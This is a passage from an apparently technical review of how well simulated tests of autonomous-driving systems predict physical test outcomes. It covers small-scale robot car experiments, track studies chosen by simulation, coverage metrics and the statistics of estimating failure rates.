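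The coverage figure reaches 100% after the first pass through the grid and stays there regardless of later results. The team could make it more informative by reporting how many cells had mixed verdicts and how many gave the same verdict in a second simulator. For the tests that Borg and colleagues found in PreScan, the second number would have been 211 out of 400.

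## One small vehicle tested in four setups

Two simulators can agree because they share an error, which only a physical test will expose. In a 2025 experiment in Munich, Lambertenghi and colleagues ran matching tests of a small robot car in pure simulation (SiL), with the physical car receiving simulated sensor data (ViL), in mixed reality (MR), and on a fully physical track. Pure simulation gave the wrong verdict in three of six comparisons and missed both cases in which the physical car failed. MR gave the right verdict in all six. The experiment used only three track layouts with few runs on each, so it is better evidence of how simulated verdicts go wrong than of how often they do.

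### The car, the tracks and the driving systems

The researchers used a Donkey Car, a small self-driving car with an open-source design. It carried a camera and a depth sensor with a range of 5 metres. To copy the track in simulation, they photographed the real floors and reproduced the measured lane markings.

They tested three layouts:

- **Easy layout:** two obstacles on straight stretches of a track in a robotics laboratory, where the car had time to react.
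- **Hard layout:** the same track, with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, so the car saw them late.
- **Unfamiliar room:** a different track in a larger, cluttered room, with another floor colour, thinner lane lines and no centre line.

The car drove each layout with two ADSs. One was an end-to-end neural network that used only the camera. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained it only on images from the physical camera, taken over 50 laps of the laboratory track with obstacles in various places. After mirroring, there were almost 180,000 images.

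The modular system used the depth sensor instead. It grouped nearby depth points into obstacles, planned a path around them and steered along it. This grouping follows fixed rules and involves no training, so a new floor colour should not affect it.

A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

### How the physical and simulated cars stayed together

In ViL and MR, the simulator must draw each view from the physical car's current position. Four motion-capture cameras located the car 100 times a second, with an error of about 0.4 millimetres in a calibration test. The simulator took about 12.5 milliseconds to draw each view, showing the whole scene in ViL and only the virtual obstacles in MR. The driving software then took 15 to 20 milliseconds to calculate a command, which the workstation sent to the car over Wi-Fi.

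The car received a new command about every 50 milliseconds. At 0.6 metres per second, it moved about 3 centimetres between commands, so the delay alone is unlikely to explain a collision.

MR also depends on drawing the virtual obstacle in the right place. The researchers compared virtual obstacles with physical ones at the same positions, using a score that is 1 when the two outlines overlap perfectly. The score was 0.90 for a single obstacle 1.2 metres straight ahead, but only 0.29 for two obstacles to either side at 1.6 metres. MR is therefore less trustworthy for distant obstacles near the edge of the image.

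The motion-capture cameras, which a car on a public road would not have, also gave the modular system the vehicle's position, even in the fully physical runs. The experiment therefore could not reveal localization faults.

### Which verdicts matched

The table shows the number of failed runs out of the total.

| System and layout | Reality | SiL | ViL | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
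| End-to-end, hard | 0/5 | **5/5** | **5/5** | 0/5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3/3 | **0/3** | – | 3/3 |
| Modular, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Modular, hard | 4/8 | **0/8** | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0/3 | 0/3 | – | 0/3 |

To turn these counts into verdicts, suppose a system fails a test if any of its runs fails. Each setup then falls into the verdict table from the first section as follows:

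| Setup | Agreement with reality | False alarm | False confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiL | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| ViL | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| MR | 6 | 0 | 0 |

SiL agreed with the physical track in three cases, all of them passes. A team relying on SiL would have investigated a failure that didn't occur on the track and missed the two that did.

This rule makes ViL look better than it should. On the hard layout, the modular system failed both in ViL and in reality, but in ViL it hit a different obstacle and left the lane in a different place. An engineer relying on the ViL result would have learned that something was wrong but looked for the problem in the wrong place. If a test instead passed whenever most runs succeeded, two failures in eight runs would count as a pass.

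MR reproduced the failures more closely. The modular system had two collisions and two lane departures in both MR and reality, and the collisions happened at the same obstacle.

The agreement in the unfamiliar room is less impressive because only the obstacles there were virtual. The floor, lane lines and background were physical, and the surroundings probably caused the end-to-end network to fail. With MR, the team didn't have to place physical obstacles in the car's way, but they still had to take the car to the room.

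### Why the end-to-end network erred in both directions

On the hard layout, the end-to-end network failed every SiL run and passed every physical one. This was largely because it had been trained without simulated images, which did not look much like those from its camera. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against the physical ones. MR images scored 0.93, though most of each MR image came from the physical camera.

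The network passed all five simulated runs on the easy layout, so unfamiliar images alone were not enough to make it fail. It failed when the car also had to swerve around an obstacle on a bend. A network trained partly on simulated images might have passed there too, so the false alarm is partly a result of how the team trained the network.

In the unfamiliar room, the simulator instead overestimated the network's performance. The network completed every simulated run but left the track in all three physical runs, after covering 37% of it on average. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulator's unchanging visuals hid the room's unfamiliar features.

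Stocco (2026), a co-author of the experiment, summarized its result in the lecture *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* by saying that end-to-end systems appear worse in simulation than in reality and modular systems appear better. This fits the hard layout but not the unfamiliar room, where the end-to-end system looked better in simulation. Testers therefore can't correct for the simulator by judging end-to-end systems more leniently and modular systems more strictly.

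### Locating the modular system's fault

The modular system failed half of its physical runs on the hard layout but none of its SiL runs. The fault could have been in detecting obstacles, planning around them, or how the car carried out the plan. To find out which, the researchers ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure its effect. They switched off obstacle detection and gave the planner each obstacle's true position.

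| Source of obstacle positions | Failures in reality | Failures in SiL | Difference between the paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own perception | 4/8 | 0/8 | 1.37 m |
| True positions | 0/8 | 0/8 | 0.25 m |

The physical car completed all eight runs when it was given the true positions. The planner and the physical steering could therefore handle the layout, which suggests that perception caused the failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that the obstacles came into view late.

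The last column uses the Fréchet distance between two paths. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and neither can turn back, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both finish. The drop from 1.37 to 0.25 metres partly repeats what the failure count already shows, because a car that crashes halfway leaves a path that ends far from the finish.

Perception here includes the depth sensor and the software that groups its points into obstacles. The same grouping software caused no failures with simulated depth data in SiL, so the software alone doesn't explain the crashes. The simulated depth readings differed from the physical ones by about 10 centimetres on average and about a metre at worst. In MR, the average error was 3 to 4 centimetres.

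Noise in the physical sensor can't have caused the two ViL failures, because the depth data in those runs were simulated. The physical car may have approached the obstacles at slightly different angles from the simulated one, which would change when the obstacles came into view. But two failures in eight are too few to establish a separate cause.

This kind of ablation is a low-effort way to diagnose a modular ADS after simulated and physical test results disagree. It would not have worked for the end-to-end network, which has no separate list of obstacles to replace.

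### Errors in throttle, steering and braking

The researchers also measured how accurately the simulated car moved. They recorded the throttle and steering commands from the physical runs and replayed them in SiL and ViL, repeating each test five times.

| Measurement | Physical car | Difference in SiL | Difference in ViL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at constant throttle | 2.87 m | +0.87 m | −0.01 m |
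| Average speed at constant throttle | 0.61 m/s | −0.43 m/s | −0.07 m/s |
| Radius of left turns | 1.79 m | −0.81 m | 0.00 m |
| Radius of right turns | 1.14 m | −0.16 m | 0.00 m |
| Braking distance | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | +0.05 m |

The first two SiL figures seem inconsistent, since a car that travels farther in the same time must have a higher average speed. In the steering tests, the simulated car turned much too tightly to the left but fairly accurately to the right, probably because its makers calibrated it on right turns. On sharp turns, its path differed from the physical car's by 0.38 metres even when the software could correct the steering along the way.

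ViL's errors are mostly near zero, as expected, because the physical car itself drives in that setup. An exception is the braking distance, which ViL overestimated by 5 centimetres, a larger error than SiL's, although ViL reproduced the deceleration better than SiL did.

These measurements help separate the effects of movement and images on the end-to-end network. ViL replaces SiL's simulated movement with physical movement but keeps the images simulated. The network again failed all five runs on the hard layout in ViL, after 43% of the lap instead of 44%, which suggests that inaccurate movement didn't cause the failures. MR keeps the physical movement but uses mostly physical images, and the failures disappeared. Physical movement therefore doesn't make a test realistic for a perception fault if the car's software still receives simulated images.

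In a lecture, Stocco calls perception, rather than actuation, the dominant source of failure. That is well supported for this car, which could stop in 18 centimetres. It may not hold for a car at motorway speed, where a small error in tyre grip can add several metres to the braking distance. In the race-car study at Monza, simplifying the vehicle model changed how the car drove.

### How much chance could explain

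With so few runs, some of these differences could be luck. Fisher's exact test measures how easily that could happen. For the modular system on the hard layout, SiL and reality together had 16 runs and 4 failures. If the setup made no difference, the failures would be spread at random over the 16 runs. All four would fall among the eight physical runs with a probability of

C(8,4) / C(16,4) = 70 / 1,820 ≈ 0.038

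where C(8,4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from eight. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.08. By the usual threshold of 0.05, this is suggestive but not conclusive.

| Comparison | Failures | p |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, hard: SiL and reality | 5/5 and 0/5 | 0.008 |
| Modular, hard: SiL and reality | 0/8 and 4/8 | 0.08 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room: SiL and reality | 0/3 and 3/3 | 0.10 |
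| Modular, hard: ViL and reality | 2/8 and 4/8 | 0.61 |
| Modular, hard: ViL and SiL | 2/8 and 0/8 | 0.47 |

The false alarm on the hard layout is thus the best-established disagreement. The two cases of false confidence matter more for safety but have weaker support. In the unfamiliar room, three runs per setup cannot produce a p-value below 0.10, so no result could have reached 0.05. The ablation makes the modular result more credible by identifying a plausible cause, although its own comparison (4/8 against 0/8) is no stronger statistically. ViL's two failures are compatible with it being as realistic as the physical test or as misleading as SiL.

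The exact match between MR and reality on the modular system is also based on few runs. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%, so the true rates in MR and reality could differ considerably.

Lambertenghi and colleagues ran each physical test in the laboratory at least five times and continued until at least four runs had succeeded. Any test that went beyond five runs therefore ended with a success, which makes its failure rate look slightly too low. With 4 failures in 8 runs, the rate is 50%, but leaving out the last run gives 4 in 7, or 57%. Under this rule, a system that always failed on the physical track could never have completed the procedure.

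A larger limitation is that repeated runs on one layout test only one situation. The p-value of 0.008 shows that SiL and reality differ on that bend, with those obstacles and that network, but not how often they would differ on other tracks. Only six comparisons address that question, and the researchers designed one of the layouts to be difficult. Even if the six were a random sample, MR's perfect record would be compatible with a wrong verdict in up to 39% of similar tests, at 95% confidence.

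A team that ran the modular system only once on the hard layout with the physical vehicle would have had about an even chance of seeing it pass and recording agreement with SiL.

### The earlier comparison in "Mind the Gap!"

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) had already compared a Donkey Car with its simulated copy. They tested far more conditions than the Munich team but only two setups, simulation and reality. Their car was a sixteenth of normal size and drove at up to 5 km/h around an 11-metre track without obstacles, so its only task was to stay on the track.

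The researchers trained two versions of each of three lane-keeping networks, one on simulated images and one on physical ones. All six versions drove 50 laps without leaving the track. The team then corrupted the live camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths. This gave 285 combinations of network, effect and strength, and they ran one lap of each in simulation and one in reality. They scored each lap from 0 (success) to 15 (leaving the track for good in its first section).

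The scores were the same in 58% of the combinations, worse in simulation in 15% and worse in reality in 27%. Verdicts can match even when scores differ, so 58% is not the share of matching verdicts. For example, two cars that leave the track at different bends have both failed, but their scores are different.

Readers can approximately reconstruct the verdict table from the paper's other results. The paper's totals differ slightly between tables, so the second row is less certain than the first.

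| | Physical lap passed | Physical lap failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated lap passed** | 61 | 25 |
| **Simulated lap failed** | about 18 | about 181 |

The verdicts agreed in about 85% of the combinations, mostly because severe corruption made the car fail both in simulation and physically. But of the 86 combinations that passed in simulation, 25 (29%) failed physically. A validation team would care more about this failure rate, since it relies on simulated passes as evidence of safety.

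The cars had particular trouble with changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation, passing 18 of 45 such tests in simulation but only 7 in reality. With reduced image resolution, they passed more tests in reality (35) than in simulation (30).

The researchers also tried adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the image calculated to make the network steer wrongly. The outcome was worse in simulation than in reality in 16 of 36 combinations, and it was never worse in reality. They concluded that such attacks can be tested in simulation alone. Testing this way is reasonable for finding weaknesses to this one kind of attack, but it would produce many false alarms.

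In normal driving, the networks' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between simulation and the real world, but the car's position on the track differed. A team that compared only the networks' outputs would have concluded that simulation matched reality.

*Mind the Gap!* used different versions of each network in the simulated and physical cars, whereas a company validating a finished ADS would run the same software in both. Some disagreements may therefore come from the training and not from the simulator, a weakness that the Munich experiment avoided. But testing each network on the kind of image it was trained on removed the handicap that the Munich network had in simulation. This may be why simulation in *Mind the Gap!* was more often too lenient than too harsh. Each lap was run only once, so random variation could also explain some of the differences.

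Stocco and colleagues suggested using the simulated results to decide which physical tests to run. They measured how uncertain each network was in simulation and selected the passes with uncertainty above the median. This would have halved the physical tests and caught 21 of the 25 failures. They reported the four missed failures as 5% of the tests, but they were 16% of the failures the selection was supposed to find.

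### Whether the results apply to full-size cars

A scale car is cheap and its crashes harm nobody, so researchers can use it for tests that would be dangerous with a full-size car. Unlike a simulation, a scale car also has physical sensors and motors. But Lambertenghi and colleagues caution in their 2026 survey that physical runs on scaled vehicles are not enough on their own to establish how a full-size vehicle would behave.

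*A Survey on Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) lists several limits of testing with small cars. They usually drive indoors and may rely on positioning systems that are not available outside. They don't reproduce changes in load, tyre wear or suspension settings. None of the testbeds in the survey had the mixture of human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists found on a street.

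One counterargument comes from Buckingham's π theorem, under which a physical relationship can be written in terms of ratios without units. If two vehicles of different sizes have the same ratios, they should move in the same way. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites earlier work that derived scaling rules from this theorem and found that scaled vehicles behaved similarly to full-size ones.

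One ratio for comparing cornering across scales is v² / (gR), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and R is the radius of the bend. For a full-size car, the equivalent bend has 16 times the radius it has for a 1:16 model, so the ratio stays the same if the full-size car drives √16 = 4 times as fast. The *Mind the Gap!* car at 5 km/h therefore corners like a full-size car at 20 km/h.

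Other properties don't scale with the car's size. The full-size car takes four times as long to go round the larger bend, so a 50-millisecond computing delay in the model has the same effect as a 200-millisecond delay in the full-size car. The scaling also doesn't account for glare on a camera or how a wet road reflects laser light. It therefore supports using small cars to study movement more than using them to study perception, where most of the disagreements in the Munich experiment occurred.

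More recent tests with a full-size Volkswagen Passat provide some direct evidence. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) corrupted live lidar data while a modular ADS steered the car past parked vehicles at 20 km/h. In the successful runs, the software still detected at least 94% of nearby vehicles on average. But during the tests, detections vanished and reappeared from one frame to the next, which the researchers think could explain some collisions.

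Results from recorded data did not predict these failures well. One type of noise removed at most about 5% of detections from the recordings, but the car failed at every strength tested. Thinning out the lidar points removed up to 35% of them, yet the car completed its route at the highest strength. The car's failures support the idea that brief perception faults can cause a full-size car to crash, but the researchers did not run matching simulations, so the tests don't show whether simulation would give the same verdicts.

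Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with the same car in *Cam2Sim*. Their end-to-end network was trained on real-world images and controlled only the steering on a 450-metre residential street in Munich. They rebuilt the street in the CARLA simulator and tested the network on CARLA's own images and on images rendered from recordings of the street. Jannussi's thesis, *Sim-to-Real Autonomous Driving Testing via Scene Reconstruction and Neural Rendering*, extends the comparison to three kinds of weather and three rendering methods. The table gives the failures in three runs.

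| Weather | Physical car | CARLA's images | Gaussian splatting | Neural radiance field | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Cloudy | 0/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 |
| Snowy | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

With CARLA's images, the network produced false alarms in sunny and cloudy weather, as the small car's network had on the hard layout. Its failures in snow matched reality only because it failed in all the weather conditions. A simulated test that always fails never creates false confidence, but it can't be used to tell safe conditions from dangerous ones.

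Gaussian splatting gave the right verdict in all three kinds of weather, but the tests covered only one street with no moving traffic, and the renderer was trained on recordings of that street. In the cloudy runs, the simulated car passed even though it was outside the range of the physical car's paths 67% of the time. In one snowy run, it drove farther than the physical car ever had and stopped soon after because the renderer had no recorded views from there.

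## Track tests chosen by simulation

Track time is expensive, so a team with thousands of simulated results can check only a few of them on a track. In 2020 Daniel Fremont and colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley, and the American Automobile Association, used simulated results to choose which tests to repeat on a track. Almost all the tests that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, but so were more than a third of those that were unsafe in simulation. Simulation was still a useful guide to where the car might fail, but tests chosen because they look dangerous can't show how often a car would fail in service.

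### From a written scenario to a track test

Fremont and colleagues used two tools from Berkeley. One of them, Scenic, is a programming language for describing traffic scenes in which some details are random. A tester might write that a pedestrian steps off the kerb 1 to 5 seconds after the car sets off and walks at 1 to 2 metres per second. Each time the program runs, it draws a value from each range, so one short program defines a huge number of concrete scenarios.

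The other tool, VerifAI, runs these scenarios in a simulator and searches for ones that break a safety requirement. The search works best with a score that separates a near miss from a comfortable pass. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, required the centres of two vehicles to stay at least 5 metres apart. A natural score is the smallest distance in metres during the run, minus 5. A smallest distance of 8 metres scores +3 and is clearly safe, 5.2 metres scores +0.2 and is marginal, and 4 metres scores −1 and is unsafe. Fremont and colleagues also sorted their simulated cases into safe, marginal and unsafe.

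VerifAI can search in several ways. One sampler spreads the tests evenly over the ranges. Another, which Viswanadha and colleagues added after the track study, divides each range into equal buckets and next tests the bucket with the highest value of

share of failures + √(2 ln t / T)

where t is the number of tests so far and T is the number in that bucket. Suppose that after 100 tests, one bucket has had 40 tests and 10 failures, and another has had 4 tests and none. The first scores 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73 and the second 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the sampler tries the second. It returns to known trouble spots only after it has looked elsewhere.

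In the track study's scenario, a pedestrian crosses a car's path. The simulator contained a digital copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. According to *LGSVL Simulator* (2020), written by the simulator's makers, the teams tested thousands of Scenic scenarios in this copy and selected several representative ones for the real site. There, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, an open-source ADS, drove towards a dummy pedestrian.

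### How often the track agreed

Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. The smallest whole numbers that give these percentages are 5 of 8 and 14 of 15, which fill in the verdict table like this:

| | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe in simulation** | 14 | 1 |
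| **Unsafe in simulation** | 3 | 5 |

The false alarm rate is 3 of 8, or 37.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 76%. The false confidence rate is 1 of 15, or 6.7%, with an interval from 0.2% to 32%. These intervals assume independent tests. Repeated runs of the same few cases provide less information than 23 separate cases, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Even so, the simulated results were informative. If they were unrelated to the track results, at least five of the six unsafe track results would fall among the eight simulated failures less than 1% of the time. The simulator's makers concluded that it was effective at identifying relevant track tests, and the results for this one scenario support that conclusion.

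Even with a low rate of false confidence, simulation can miss many physical failures, because most simulated tests pass. Suppose a team runs 1,000 simulated tests, of which 950 pass and 50 fail, and the two rates from the track apply to all of them. About 31 of the 50 failures would also fail physically, as would about 63 of the 950 passes. About two-thirds of the physical failures would then be among the tests that passed in simulation, which the team had no apparent reason to repeat on the track.

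The study's measurements are now mainly of historical interest because its simulator and driving software date from before 2021, and LG stopped developing the simulator in 2022. Other teams still use the same basic procedure of searching in simulation and then testing a few cases physically.

### What happens to a scenario on a track

Timing is a common reason physical tests differ from their simulated versions. A car at 20 km/h covers 2.8 metres in half a second. If the dummy starts half a second late, a near miss can become a comfortable pass, even if the simulator is perfect and the driving software is unchanged.

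In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe tests at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. They mounted a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a real car can drive over without damage. Precise satellite receivers tracked the platforms and the car, and the platforms adjusted their movement so that each encounter began at the planned distance and speed. The car under test received no information from this equipment.

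Some scenarios still don't transfer. Waymo's *Challenges for the evaluation of automated driving* describes track procedures in which parked vehicles were supposed to hide a hazard. The company's automated driving system (ADS) could see over them, so the intended conflict didn't arise until testers used larger vehicles such as trucks. The ADS also slowed in advance because of parked cars and junctions that the written procedure didn't mention. A tester who recorded only "no collision" would have counted the situation as covered, although the car never faced it.

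Dummies on platforms follow programmed paths, so they can't make eye contact or jump back as a pedestrian might. Staging dense traffic would require many such platforms. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that testers on a proving ground can't reproduce environmental conditions at will. If a simulated failure occurred in fog at dusk, the team may be unable to recreate those conditions on the day it has booked the track.

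### Choosing twelve physical tests

The best choice of physical tests depends on what the team wants to learn. Suppose the simulator gives 300 clear passes, 40 marginal passes and 20 failures in the 360-cell grid, and the physical verdict would differ in 6 of the clear passes, 10 of the marginal passes and 8 of the failures. The table gives the average number of errors that twelve track tests would reveal.

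| Tests chosen from | False confidence found | False alarms found |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failures | 0 | 4.8 |
| Marginal passes | 3.0 | 0 |
| All cells at random | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Testing simulated failures on the track is sensible for debugging, because engineers learn which faults are worth fixing. They can first rerun the failures in a second simulator to remove some of the doubtful ones. Sorokin and colleagues do this, keeping only failures that recur in another simulator.

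In this example, marginal passes are the best place to look for false confidence. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, made an early case for searching near performance boundaries, where a small change in the test has a large effect on the result. Tu (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates results between tested points and how uncertain those estimates are. The method then divides the scenario space by a probability threshold.

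But the simulator determines which passes look marginal. If it leaves out spray, a test that the physical car would fail in spray may look like a clear pass. Six of the 16 cases of false confidence in the example are of this kind, and more testing at the simulated boundary would not find them. *Mind the Gap!* had a similar problem when its selection by uncertainty missed four of 25 physical failures.

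Random tests find few errors, but they are the only ones in the table that can estimate the rate of disagreement over the whole grid without further correction. They may also leave out something important, since twelve random cells have about an 11% chance of including no cyclist. Choosing tests for coverage prevents such omissions, though it wouldn't necessarily find more errors than choosing at random.

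Researchers have also tried to make very small test sets more representative. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) treats each test as evidence about similar scenarios and uses simple stand-in models of a car to choose and weight the tests. In experiments with vehicles cutting in, the method gave smaller and less variable errors than conventional testing. A follow-up, *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024), assumes that the car's performance is a weighted average of the performance of several stand-ins. This is risky for finding new faults, because if every stand-in passes a scenario, so does every average of them.

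*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) instead assigns each test to a SiL setup, a HiL rig or a test vehicle by comparing the test's needs with the capabilities and validity of each. The spray test would then go to the test vehicle even if it clearly passed in simulation, provided someone knew that the simulator's spray model was inadequate.

### Safe zones for a stunt manoeuvre

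Choosing physical tests that the vehicle is expected to fail can be too dangerous. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, studied J-turns, in which a car reverses, spins by 180° and drives away forwards. They varied six conditions in CARLA, including weather, reversing speed and the point at which the controller ends the spin, which gave 1,152 combinations. The car passed if it turned to within 10° of 180° and had stopped spinning and sliding by the end. It passed 195 tests (16.9%), compared with a reported success rate of about 90% in the conditions used for training.

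The researchers also tested a search meant to find the boundary with fewer runs. It starts with the extremes of each range. If two points on the same line differ in whether they pass, it tests the point halfway between them, and repeats this until it locates the change. It then tests the middle of the grid and every neighbour of each pass. When applied to the logged results, the search needed 631 of the 1,152 runs and found 181 of the 195 passes.

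All 195 passes had at least one failing neighbour, so the search had covered 93% of the boundary. The uncovered 7% included two small groups of passes at high reversing speeds. By a simpler measure, the share of individual settings tested at least once, coverage was 100%.

The choice of pass criterion affected the apparent safe zones even more. The simulator setup's built-in score allowed an error of 25° and included any turning after the manoeuvre ended. Its results differed from those of the stricter criterion in 191 runs. A team that used the built-in score to choose its safest physical test would have started with the combination of speed and steering settings that had the highest success rate, 54%, but that combination had no passes under the stricter criterion.

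Chandra Shekar and colleagues then performed two J-turns with a Mini Cooper in an empty car park, at a low speed where the simulator predicted that the turn could succeed.

| Measurement | First physical run | Second physical run | Average of simulated passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.55 m/s² | 4.88 m/s² | 17.03 m/s² |
| Peak roll | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° |

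Both physical turns met the heading requirement, but the simulated forces were far too high and the simulated car's body barely rolled. In the simulated runs from the training conditions, the peak force was about 4.9 times the car's weight, which no tyre could produce on asphalt. Higher speed explains part of the difference in acceleration, since the cars in those runs reached 12.8 metres per second and the Mini only 5.6. It doesn't explain why the simulated car rolled less, so the researchers suspected that the suspension model was too stiff.

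At 95% confidence, two passes rule out only failure rates above 78%, and the team had picked a setting that looked safe. No physical test matched any of the 957 simulated failures. Some of those failures may be false alarms. For example, all 288 runs that began half a second after the simulator placed the car in the scene failed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. A real car would already have settled.

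### Measuring coverage from sensor data

Testers can compare sensor recordings from simulated and physical runs to see what the car encountered in each, whereas a label such as "junction, rain, night, cyclist" describes what the tester planned.

*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) combines the sensor readings with the area the car could physically reach, given its speed and dynamics. The method ignores obstacles outside that area, because they are unlikely to affect the car's next decision, and reduces the remaining space to a simple geometric shape. Two moments with the same shape count as one situation, and a new shape increases coverage.

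As a simplified example, suppose software records the distance to the nearest obstacle in five directions and sorts each distance into one of four bands. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible patterns, though some may never occur. If track runs produce 40 patterns and the simulated tests produced only 30 of those, the simulated tests missed ten patterns that occurred on the track, even if both sets of tests covered the same labels.

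Hildebrandt and colleagues found a high positive correlation between PhysCov and the number of crashes that tests revealed, using two vehicles in two simulators. Such a correlation is most informative when the test sets are the same size, because running more tests tends to increase both coverage and crashes. They also applied PhysCov to a dataset from a real vehicle.

Tests with the same pattern can have different verdicts, because a wet road and a dry one can have the same geometry but require different braking distances. Sensor noise can also inflate physical coverage, since false lidar points from spray may create new patterns in a familiar scene. Coarser distance bands would reduce this problem but merge more situations that are different.

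Other methods describe more than free space. *S3C* (2024) measures coverage from the meaning and arrangement of objects in a scene. *SCOUT* (2025) trains a small model to predict the coverage labels that a large vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, would assign. The small model needs little computation because it uses sensor features the car has already calculated. But it may also learn the large model's mistakes, such as overlooking a cyclist.

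### Why expected failures can't give a failure rate

Suppose a dangerous event occurs in one trip in 1,000, and the car crashes in 20% of those trips but never in the others. Its crash rate across all trips is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. A team that tests only the dangerous event will see crashes in about 20% of its tests. Those crashes are useful for fixing the car, but the 20% rate is 1,000 times the crash rate in service.

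For the same reason, Viswanadha and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the sampler that spread tests evenly but not for those that searched for failures. An evenly spread sample still gives a rate that applies in service only if the ranges in the program reflect how often each condition occurs on the road.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose measuring the probability of failure for each scenario. Testers could multiply each probability by the scenario's frequency and add the results, if they knew the frequencies and had included every scenario that causes failures. Zhao and colleagues found that neither scenario-based nor mileage-based testing is always better.

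Importance sampling allows dangerous events to be tested more often than they occur in normal driving, with a correction afterwards. Each failure receives the weight p / q, where p is the event's probability in normal driving and q is its probability in the tests. If half of 1,000 tests contain the dangerous event from the example, about 100 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, which is the correct rate. The correction fails if the tests leave out an event that causes crashes, because there are no results from that event to weight.

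Liu and colleagues used this method in a simulated copy of Mcity. Surrounding vehicles sometimes made dangerous manoeuvres on purpose, and the researchers weighted the results to match ordinary traffic. After about 3,500 laps, they estimated that Autoware, an open-source ADS, would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The software received the true positions of other road users instead of sensor data, so the estimate excludes perception errors. The weights correct only for the choice of tests, and correcting an average for the simulator's errors requires paired physical tests.

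### Track comparisons since 2024

Most recent comparisons with physical vehicles report how closely measurements match, but few report how often the verdicts agree. In *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024), engineers drove a set of representative scenarios on a test track, then adjusted the simulated versions to the recorded data. This adjustment ensures that both runs contain the same event, since physical repetitions vary. But the method tests whether a simulator can reproduce a known drive, which is easier than predicting the result beforehand, as the 2020 study tried to do.

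In *Confidence Evaluation Method for Autonomous Driving Simulation Testing*, Chen, Tang and Wu (2025) ran six sets of experiments for each scenario and found correlations above 0.95 between simulated and physical control curves. A high correlation means the curves rise and fall together. If a physical car is always 1 metre closer to an obstacle than the simulated one, their distances correlate perfectly, but the physical car could fail a test that the simulated one passes. Chen and colleagues also compared the timing of control actions, which would detect some errors that correlation misses.

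Saraswat, Vishe and Singh (2026), in *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features*, compared braking response, distances between vehicles and sideways deviation for driver-assistance functions. They concluded that simulation could replace physical tests in selected scenarios and proposed correlation thresholds for choosing them. These thresholds would be more convincing for validation if they also limited the number of false passes.

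Success rates are closer to pass/fail verdicts. *REAP* (2026) tested a parking system trained in a simulator built from recordings of real places. In the narrow slots of mechanical car parks, the system succeeded in 70% of simulated attempts and 55% of physical ones. The paper describes these results as broadly consistent. But if both percentages applied to the same attempts, at least 15% of them would be cases of false confidence, where the system succeeded in simulation but failed physically. The share could be higher if some simulated failures succeeded physically.

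*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes more than 10,000 simulated scenarios and a limited number of physical runs, which confirmed that perception deteriorated as expected. The simulated and physical results agree on the direction of the effect, which is weaker evidence than matching test verdicts.

The Mcity team's ten physical tests with dummies can't be used to fill in the verdict table either. A Tesla Model 3 passed all ten, five with a car turning left across its path and five with a child crossing the road. In simulation, Autoware had collided in 56% of the left-turn runs and 79% of the child-crossing runs. The difference isn't evidence about the simulator, because the two cars used different driving software.

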